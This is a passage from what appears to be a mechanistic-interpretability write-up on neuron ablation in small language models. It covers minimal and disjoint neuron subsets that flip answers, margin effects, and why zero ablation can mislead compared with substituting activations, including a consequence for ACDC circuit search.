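
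| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest flipping subset, Lion King | Flipped questions with disjoint flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Twelve randomly chosen neurons never flipped an answer. On other questions, the smallest flipping subset was often much smaller, and in several cases one neuron was enough. The last column counts questions on which two subsets with no neuron in common each flipped the answer. For Llama and Gemma, the Lion King question can't be one of these, because two non-overlapping subsets of seven or eight neurons would need at least 14 neurons and the group has only 12.

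Disjoint subsets don't have to be duplicates of each other. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the original margin is 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, so the 12 can be split into three disjoint subsets that each flip it. If the model is more confident and the margin is 7.5, flipping the answer takes eight of the same neurons, and any two subsets of eight share at least four.

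The results fit this picture fairly well. The summed effects of single neurons accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, although a subset's combined effect was usually somewhat smaller than the sum. Disjoint flipping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data and treats the comparison as exploratory.

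Flipping an answer is also easier than producing it. The subsets show how few neurons can push the model towards "Simba", but they don't show which neurons it needs to arrive at "Scar". They are minimal only among the 12 neurons that Yavuz selected, mostly for their individual effects, so other neurons in the model might also flip the answer.

In a separate experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, a group of neurons passed the usual checks but showed no sign of carrying relevant information. The model had to choose which of two cities was a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered its margin between the two cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons also had similar effects on rephrased and new questions. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with values from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed.

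This is because these activations were nearly the same on every question. A typical activation was about 2.5 in size and differed from its average by only about 0.1. Zeroing the neurons therefore removed a constant that the model relies on, not information about a particular country. Substituting values from other questions revealed this, but comparing the neurons with random ones couldn't.

Circuit searches that replace the values of removed edges with zeros have the same problem, because they have to keep every edge that supplies such a constant, even if it carries nothing specific to the task. This may be one reason ACDC kept about 2,200 edges on the name task with zeros but only about 350 with values from corrupted prompts.
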